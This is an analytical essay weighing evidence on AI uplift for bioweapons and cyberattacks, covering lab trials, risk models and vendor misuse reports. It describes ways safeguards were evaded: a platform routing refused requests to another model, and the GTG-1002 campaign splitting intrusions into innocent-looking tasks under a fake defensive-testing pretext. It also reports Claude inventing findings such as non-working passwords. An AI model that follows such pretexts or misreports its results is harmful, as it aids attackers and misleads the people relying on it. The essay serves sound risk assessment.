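Two earlier bench trials were much smaller. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had ever worked in a wet lab. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They had about three days to insert a ring of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein.

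On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but it reports only two successes, one from each attempt.

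The researchers' observations are more useful than their numbers. In early practice runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that future trials should concentrate on recording how AI helps or misleads people, because people vary too much for formal statistical tests to make sense. Detailed records are valuable, but the question for officials in 2023 was how much more people could do with AI, and a trial of ten people is too small to answer it, however detailed its records. Random assignment deals with differences between people if the groups are large enough.

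Anthropic ran the other small trial. Gupta and colleagues, in their review of earlier studies, list it as a controlled laboratory test in 2025 with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. With so few people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

No published bench trial has yet given novices access to 2026 models. In November 2026, Reflection AI reported that it was in the early stages of its own wet-lab trials, for models more capable than Beam.

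### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the Active Site result as proof that tacit knowledge protects society, because a chatbot cannot teach manual skills. The participants' opinions were consistent with this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense because video can show how to handle cells better than text can. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

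*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, complicates this explanation. It examined molecular cloning, the one task on which the AI group had done worse. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the right materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most appeared to have failed at the bench.

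But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including wrong ones. When the new team checked which pieces people had used in their last attempt, only 33 had chosen correctly, and four of those had used the wrong method. That left 29 people with a real chance of success. The 12 who succeeded are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56. The conversations showed that the models had often given incorrect advice.

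The 41% figure probably overstates the average novice's ability. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. Even so, the analysis shows that many participants went wrong before their manual skill could make a difference. This adds to concerns about future models, because developers can correct a model's bad advice much faster than a novice can gain years of practice.

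Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, report that the models of 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is the strongest reason to think that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but that is still a prediction, because a novice given a correct answer must then recognise it, follow it and keep the cells alive. The forecasters, who made their second set of predictions before this analysis appeared, expected only a small change. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

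The participants may also not have got as much help from the models as they could have. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. If they had mainly needed more practice with AI, the heaviest users would probably have done best. In the cell culture task, the only one with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did not do significantly better. This is not conclusive, because someone can use AI heavily and still ask poor questions. A better test would be a trial in which some novices first spend several weeks learning to use AI well.

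### Trained people and determined attackers

Other critics think Active Site tested the wrong people. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift for experts matters more and will come first. Someone who knows how to work in a laboratory can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, and has fewer gaps for AI to fill. The screen-based evidence gives the post's argument some support, since experts in OpenAI's GPT-4 study gained more than students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, likewise suggests that how much AI helps may depend on the user's expertise, and that specialists may use AI to move into neighbouring fields.

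However, nobody had published a bench trial of trained people by mid-2026. The closest evidence is about AI models and doesn't compare groups of people. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, on an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed improvements to a molecular cloning procedure and revised them after each round of laboratory results. The experiment suggests how a professional might benefit, but it can't show how much more the professional would achieve than a colleague with a search engine.

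A trial of experts would be harder to run. Experts vary more than novices, from recent graduates to professors with twenty years in virology, so researchers would need larger or more carefully matched groups. They would also have to define success for work that nobody has done before. The METR article argues that researchers should start testing designs for such trials now, which seems right, because the lack of evidence about trained people is the largest gap in the research on biological uplift.

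The objection matters less for judging the warnings of 2023. Amodei feared that many more people would gain a capability that only specialists had, so novices are the right people to test. If AI helped trained virologists a great deal and novices very little, the world would be more dangerous, but mainly because of people who were already fairly capable.

A terrorist might try harder than the participants did, working for a year instead of eight weeks, asking an experienced acquaintance for help, and studying at night, which the trial's rules forbade. But Active Site's volunteers had some motivation too. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. More time and effort would also raise the success rate of people without AI, so greater motivation would not necessarily increase uplift.

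A real attacker would have a harder time than the volunteers in several ways. Active Site gave the volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed. They did not have to connect the tasks into a single process, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. The virus was also easier to produce than influenza. Even so, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks.

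### Amodei's forecast and hands-on work

Amodei's written forecast was about models without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations". The Active Site trial comes close to meeting that condition because the ASL-3 classifiers that Anthropic added to the public version of Claude Opus 4 were off. If they had been on, they might have blocked questions about producing viruses, and a poor result could have meant only that the safeguards worked. RAND's study of the 2023 models has this problem. In the Active Site trial, safeguards are a much less plausible explanation for a poor result.

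The trials did not fully meet the condition, because switching off the classifiers does not undo the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Hong and colleagues report that the models ran without classifiers, while Parry and colleagues say only that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. Refusals probably made little difference, because growing ordinary cells and producing a harmless virus are routine requests in biology.

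If the "missing pieces" include practical skill, Amodei's forecast had not come true by the summer of 2025, the start of the period he gave. Novices with the best models available did no better on the core tasks than novices without them. The difficulty of working by hand doesn't fully explain this result. The novices also lacked some knowledge, since the models often gave them wrong advice about cloning.

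The end of Amodei's forecast period, in July 2026, is harder to judge. By then the models were much better at biology, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues they no longer made some of the mistakes that had held novices back. But no public trial has shown an untrained person using one of these models to do laboratory work they could not have done without it. The hands-on part of the forecast was therefore wrong for mid-2025 and remains unproven for mid-2026. This counts only mildly against Amodei, because he had called the outcome a "substantial risk", not a certainty.

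### The UK forecast about physical obstacles

The UK government's analysts had been almost certain that physical supply chains would still hinder sophisticated attacks in 2025. The Active Site trial did not test supply chains, because the researchers gave participants everything they needed, but it does show that other physical obstacles remained. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that obtaining equipment and materials had stopped being a hindrance by the end of 2025, so the forecast was right on either reading of its deadline. It deserves little credit, though, because any remaining obstacle would have made it correct.

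The trial gives little reason for comfort. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that governments should not rely on people's inexperience for security. The trial results partly support them. More than half of the novices without AI kept human cells alive through three rounds of growth, a skill traditionally learned from a mentor, and five of the 76 completed all the core tasks. At that rate, about 66 of every thousand beginners would complete them if given a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks.

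Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill, as the UK government anticipated in 2023. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write programs for a robot that handles liquids. In three laboratory checks, programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini model got the robot to assemble DNA correctly. All the agents tested also outperformed the median human expert on a task that involved getting past the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. That screening is one of the supply-chain obstacles the UK analysts were counting on. The test did not show that anyone had obtained dangerous material, but it gives suppliers a good reason to strengthen their checks.

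## Recorded attempts at biological misuse

The volunteers in the laboratory trials had no wish to hurt anyone. The fullest record of how people who might intend harm have used AI for biology is a report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026 about misuse of its Claude models. The report also covers cyberattacks, surveillance and conventional weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

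### Five cases involving working scientists

Anthropic described five cases. All the users were working scientists who had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from certain countries. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude contributed | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and harder for the immune system to fight | Nothing at first; later, help with editing research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
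| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Several weeks of help with study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | A complete draft of a grant application in about an hour | None |
| A catalogue of venom toxins, intended to lead to painkillers and other medicines | Help with building the catalogue and software to optimise the toxins | Little |
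| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with computer modelling and progress reports | Little |

The chikungunya case worried Anthropic partly because the scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developers had set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and the research continued.

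Claude mostly saved these scientists time. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help with the bird flu project was mainly clerical. Unlike a search engine, Claude can draft a grant application in an hour, but a trained virologist can write one more slowly without AI.

Anthropic wrote of the five, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research that makes a virus more dangerous, known as gain-of-function research, can also help scientists develop vaccines or recognise a threatening natural strain. The company took the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" regularly evade its controls, not as a sign that an attack was imminent.

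Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not publish how many.

### Headlines about plots

Some news outlets went well beyond this. The headline of Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) described those actors as "plotting virus experiments". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) did include the word "possible". Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible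 efforts to build biological weapons*, opened with "several potential plots" but said in the next sentence that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

The word "blocked" also overstates how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic's filters stopped the chikungunya application but let the orthopoxvirus application through and barely hindered the work on toxins. Anthropic said it had designed the filters to keep novices from recreating known weapons, not to stop research of this kind.

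Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. But in the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, also disagreed with the stronger reading. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so there are good reasons to study them, and the US military pays for similar research to protect its troops. Koblentz accepted that covert access could indicate a weapons programme, but said it could also mean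 that scientists wanted the best available tools for their careers. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around a geographic block.

Anthropic answered that a capable weapons programme would look innocent. It pointed to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. That possibility is a good reason to be careful about who gets access to a powerful model, but it is not evidence about these five scientists, because an honest researcher's conversations would look innocent too.

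Outsiders can't check the underlying facts either. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, since Weber and another former official saw the report early, but reading it is different from examining the conversations behind it. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with governments and other AI companies, which may be able to confirm them.

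Combs also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show off how powerful their models are. That motive fits Anthropic's report poorly, since the company admitted that a banned operator had returned within days and that much of Claude's help was routine. The basic account of what the users asked for is probably accurate, but their intentions remain unknown.

### Trained users and the 2023 warnings

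Amodei had warned that AI would increase the number of people capable of biological misuse. The scientists in Anthropic's report already had that capability or were close to it, and several apparently had access to specialised laboratories. Their cases are more relevant to Jason Matheny's warning that AI might help people design pathogens worse than those found in nature, although Anthropic did not show that Claude had helped anyone create one.

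Novices may still be trying, even though none appear in the report. Anthropic chose the five cases to illustrate difficult judgements about dual-use research, so it would have had little reason to include a beginner who openly asked for a weapon and was refused.

### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Police and prosecutors have documented attackers with much less training who used chatbots, but mostly to ask about explosives. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself just before his Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue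 of harms involving AI, OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but an ordinary search could probably have answered the questions police described.

The attacker in New Orleans on the same day had downloaded ordinary instructional videos from public accounts and built devices consistent with them, according to a criminal complaint summarised by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center. The devices failed to detonate. Detailed instructions were therefore available without a chatbot, and having them did not guarantee a working bomb.

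In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring many others. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application in which the bomber researched how to make powerful explosions. Prosecutors also alleged that an associate had sent him about 180 pounds of an explosive ingredient, paid for another 90 pounds, and spent two weeks at his home, where the two ran experiments. If so, the associate gave him materials and hands-on help that no chatbot could have provided. The chat records do not establish that the bomber needed AI.

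In a case closer to biology, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, accused a woman of putting prescription drugs in her husband's energy drink in 2025. An officer said in an affidavit, reported by The Independent, that she had used ChatGPT to look into dangerous drug combinations and the effects of three plant poisons, including ricin, which comes from castor beans. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 because they did not have enough evidence, according to 101.5 The River's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). The husband sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the chatbot had given his wife step-by-step help and advice on concealment.

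General facts about plant poisons and drug interactions are easy to find with a search engine. If ChatGPT gave advice tailored to one household, it provided more than those general facts, but the lawsuit is still pending. OpenAI said it had banned the user and cooperated with the police.

The husband also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the plan. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) describes a similar claim, made in court in November 2026, that AI had encouraged a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device. A police raid on his flat led to the evacuation of 80 properties. Uplift trials measure ability, so they can't detect whether AI makes someone more willing to act.

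Formal training does not guarantee a usable weapon either. In November 2025, Indian police arrested a doctor who they said had begun making ricin for a terrorist attack. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that investigators were still trying to establish how pure the substance was and how the suspects planned to use it.

### How little a quiet period proves

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an AI-assisted biological attack that caused mass casualties. Biological attacks on that scale are so rare anyway that the lack of a documented case is weak evidence about the risk.

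A simple calculation shows how little. Suppose attacks happen independently of one another at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is:

e^(−λT)

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet period is the one that would produce such a period 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is:

λ = 3 ÷ T

The statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the yearly attack rate at 3 divided by the number of years without an attack. After three such years, the bound is about one attack a year. Nobody seriously thinks the true rate is that high, but three years without an attack are not enough on their own to rule it out.

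The bound is even weaker for newer models. Less than a year and a half has passed since July 2025, when the period in Amodei's forecast began, and counting only that time gives an upper bound of about two attacks a year. The rule also assumes a constant rate. If AI is gradually making attacks easier, the early years are weaker evidence of the current rate.

### From a test result to an expected number of attacks

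Waiting for attacks is uninformative and dangerous, so in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used test results to try to estimate the risk. Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. The report considers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It leaves out state programmes, so it would not cover the scientists in Anthropic's report if they turned out to be working for one.

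The model has six inputs: the number of people in a group, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. Righetti compared the present with a future in which AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning. To meet that description, an AI system would have to enable an extra 10% of science and technology graduates in a randomised trial to make an influenza virus, and help people write attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory.

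For graduates, the expected number of attempts per year with AI is the number of people, multiplied by the share with the ability and the share who would try:

20,000,000 × 11% × 0.06 per million = 0.132

That is about one attempt every seven and a half years. The table shows the same calculation for all three of Righetti's groups, before adjusting for attackers the authorities stop.

| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus, now → with AI | Would try each year, per million, now → with AI | Expected attempts per year, now → with AI |
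|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates and laboratory skills | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.009 → 0.018 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.006 → 0.132 |
| Everyone else in the model | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.002 → 0.040 |
| Total | | | | 0.017 → 0.190 |

In the model, biologists with doctorates currently account for just over half of the expected attempts, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand people. With AI, graduates account for about 70%. This is the wider range of people that Amodei described. Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that less trained people would become twice as likely to try once the task was easier. A laboratory trial can't test that assumption.

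Righetti allowed for attackers who would be stopped and assumed that about one attack in five would cause an epidemic. With these assumptions, the chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker rises from 0.15% a year to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000. The death figures are averages over a small chance of a huge disaster, and in most years there would be no deaths. (The rounded figures in the table do not multiply out exactly to these totals because Righetti ran simulations with a range of values for each input.)

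The estimates are very uncertain. With AI, the 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI coach and 0.6% with it. That is some reassurance, but they made their estimates while reviewing Righetti's analysis, so his figures may have influenced theirs.

No published trial has shown that AI meets Righetti's conditions. If AI multiplied the ability of the two less trained groups by 2.6 and changed nothing else, expected attempts would rise from 0.017 to about 0.030 a year, far short of 0.190. The 2.6 is the highest risk ratio compatible with the Active Site trial's main result, and using it here assumes that the result would carry over to making influenza.

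The model also shows why the years since 2023 are too few to establish how large the risk is. The probability of three years without an epidemic from such an attack would be 99.6% if the annual chance of one were 0.15%, and 97% if it were 1%. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without such an epidemic to rule out an annual chance of 1%.

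## How attackers have used AI in cyberattacks

Between February 2024 and September 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published accounts of hackers who had used AI models. These accounts can be used to check three forecasts the UK government made in October 2023. The government said that less skilled attackers would almost certainly carry out attacks that had previously been beyond them, and that AI could make intrusions faster, more effective and larger. It also said that criminals would be less likely to succeed with novel malware than with AI-assisted crimes such as scams.

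The UK government also thought that experiments in using AI to find software flaws and evade detection were "significantly less mature" than its use for phishing and replicating malware. Overall, the analysts expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones. The forecasts have to be judged both as of spring 2025 and as of the end of that year, so the date of each case matters as much as what happened in it.

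### Routine help in 2023 and early 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to governments. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) traced two of the groups to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on the country's nuclear programme and drafted messages probably meant to deceive them. The Iranian group had a model write phishing emails, including one that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the hackers had built. All five groups got help with ordinary programming. When one of the Chinese groups asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

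Microsoft concluded that the hackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had seen a significant attack that used the models they monitored closely, or any particularly novel technique. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) added that GPT-4 offered attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could already do with public non-AI tools. OpenAI based this claim on earlier red-teaming with outside experts. It had a commercial reason to reassure people about its product, but its conclusion is consistent with the requests that Microsoft described.

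The five groups were professional hackers with state resources, so their habits are weak evidence of what AI does for less skilled attackers. They were also a small sample of the more than 300 groups Microsoft was tracking at the time.

In 2023, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency expected "a bunch of examples" of attackers using AI successfully by late April 2024. Ten weeks before that deadline, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were in a good position to know, had found plenty of AI use by attackers but no significant attack. Joyce was right that attackers would take up AI, but these reports do not confirm the success he predicted. The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 claim that attackers were already using AI to compromise more victims looks exaggerated given what the two companies found five months later. The department's more cautious forecast, that AI would "likely" bolster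 adversaries' tactics, holds up if small gains in productivity count.

In mid-2024, specialists still disagreed about AI's effect on malware. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, a briefing paper from the Alan Turing Institute (Mercer and Watson, 2024), some feared sophisticated new threats, while others thought AI merely automated the assembly of malicious code already on the internet.

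### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

The first detailed case of an unskilled person making malware with AI appeared in August 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described someone in the UK who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at prices from $400 to $1,200. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller did not seem able to write the encryption, or fix problems with the more complex parts, without Claude.

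This is unusually good evidence for the first UK forecast, because Anthropic could see what the seller was asking for help with. Most investigators see only the finished malware and have to guess how skilled its author was. The case shows that an unskilled person could make and sell ransomware, but Anthropic did not identify any victims, so it doesn't show that anyone used the ransomware successfully. It is also unclear how much of the version on sale in January came from Claude, since the seller kept improving the product. AI made it easier to become a supplier, but this matters less to potential victims because unskilled criminals could already rent ransomware from people who knew how to write it.

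Anthropic called the ransomware "novel malware". The code was new, but it used standard encryption and known methods of avoiding detection. This broadly fits the more sceptical view that Mercer and Watson described.

Anthropic's clearest example of people using AI to do what they apparently could not do alone was fraud. North Korean workers have for years used false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies, and their salaries help pay for the country's weapons programmes. The workers used to need years of training at elite universities. Those Anthropic found appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. About 80% of their use of Claude was consistent with active employment. This kind of impersonation counts towards the first UK forecast, but Anthropic did not say when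 these workers began to depend on Claude, so it is unclear whether the case falls before spring 2025.

### AI agents inside victims' networks

The same report described a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen files. It also read victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand. In ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and some demands were higher.

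Anthropic argued that one person could now have the impact of a criminal team. Targeting seventeen organisations in a month is a lot for one person, though Anthropic had no similar criminal working without AI for comparison. The case is weaker evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill, because the criminal had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience.

A Chinese group had also used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam, mainly for advice and programming. The group appears to have broken into telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic reported the campaign in August 2025, so it must have started by late 2024, making it one of the few serious intrusions on record that began before the earlier deadline. But the hackers were skilled, and Anthropic did not measure how much time Claude saved them.

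In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

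The hackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually. They gave these tasks to several copies of Claude Code and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test. Claude then explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The hackers approved the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take.

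Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter article about the campaign, Anthropic put the number of important human decisions at perhaps four to six per target campaign. The percentage is rough and does not account for the quality of the work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

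The GTG-1002 campaign is strong evidence that AI can increase the speed and scale of an intrusion. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. The campaign is much weaker evidence that AI makes intrusions more effective, because most of the roughly 30 targets apparently kept the attackers out and nobody knows how a human team would have done against them. The group relied almost entirely on open-source security tools and needed little custom malware. The UK analysts had expected AI to speed up intrusions through phishing and replicated malware, but they did not mention an agent that runs existing tools for the attacker.

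### Google's evidence on new malware

Google monitors misuse of its Gemini models and investigates break-ins at other organisations, so it sees a different set of attackers. In January 2025 it found, much as Microsoft had a year earlier, that attackers were using Gemini to be more productive but were not gaining new capabilities. Its assessment had changed by November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported the first malware that queries a language model while running. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, but this kind can have the model write some of them during the attack, so security software has less fixed code to recognise.

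Google listed five malware families with new AI features. Two were experimental, including one designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, hourly in one version. Its author had disabled part of the self-rewriting function, and Google found that the malware could not yet break into anything. Attackers had used the other three families in real operations, although one of them did not call a model and only contained text meant to confuse AI security tools.

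The most important of the five was PROMPTSTEAL, which Google found in use against Ukraine in June 2025. It used an openly available Chinese model to generate commands for collecting documents and system information. Google attributed it to APT28, a name for roughly the same Russian military intelligence group that had used OpenAI's models to research satellites and radar in 2023. In about two years, the group had gone from using models for background research to using one in its malware. The technique was new, but it probably gave the attackers only a modest benefit, because the commands were simple and a competent programmer could have written them in advance.

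Criminals were also buying AI tools from one another. Google found that the underground market had matured during 2025 and that almost every notable tool on offer was advertised as helping with phishing. These advertisements are evidence of demand but a poor guide to whether the tools work. Using AI could also expose attackers. An Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key, and Google used the information to disrupt the group's operations.

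In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a short update, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, covering the last three months of 2025. Attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. So even at the end of the looser forecast period, much of what Google saw was attackers doing familiar work faster.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that well-known criminal groups had written an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and planned to use it on a large scale. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not think the model was Gemini. The exploit got around a second login check, but only for an attacker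 who already had a valid password. Google said its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own mistakes had probably interfered with the attack. Google also found that attackers, like other users, most often used language models for research and troubleshooting.

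### Espionage, theft and hacktivism in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the report that described the five biology cases, also describes cyber cases, which involved much more automation. Anthropic disrupted all of the cyber cases between December 2025 and August 2026. None involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

One group, whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in drone technology. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, modify and rebuild it until they no longer did. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a hacking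 tool, because the attacker must then write a new one. Automatic rebuilding reduces that advantage, though Anthropic said only that attackers could outpace defenders "at least in theory".

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in them. In another case, the attackers used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The same affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers.

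Anthropic also described a single French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political motives) who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations in spring 2026 and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist used stolen access keys to run Claude at other people's expense, and built a search site that exposed people linked to the targeted political movement. Claude helped develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that many websites run on, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

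Anthropic concluded that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The hacktivist case supports this better than the Russian one, since one person did what would once have taken a team. But saving that labour does not prove that the person lacked the skill to do the work. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group in the same report were still undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security company, so their case is weak evidence that novices can carry out advanced attacks.

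People also made the main decisions, including whom to attack and how to profit. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Some attackers found new flaws, but Anthropic said that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Most began with stolen passwords, phishing or outdated software. This fits the UK analysts' view that AI would mostly amplify existing risks, although the cases came too late to count towards their forecast.

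### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a broader view, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers kept only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of hacking techniques. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

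Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts, or 67.3%, used AI for malware, and that 574, or 69%, used it to develop attack capabilities of any kind. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI for "lateral movement", moving from one system to another inside a victim's network. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also gives 67.3% for malware. Secondary coverage often cites that figure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes it as the share of accounts that used AI for offensive tooling and, more specifically, to write malware; the second description is accurate.

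Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding separate scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. A more traditional formula would multiply them. If an account scored 25 for threat, 25 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact because Anthropic knew of no victim, addition would give 50 and multiplication would give 0. Addition makes sense because Anthropic wanted to catch people who had built a working weapon but not yet used it. It also means that a high score is not evidence that anyone suffered harm.

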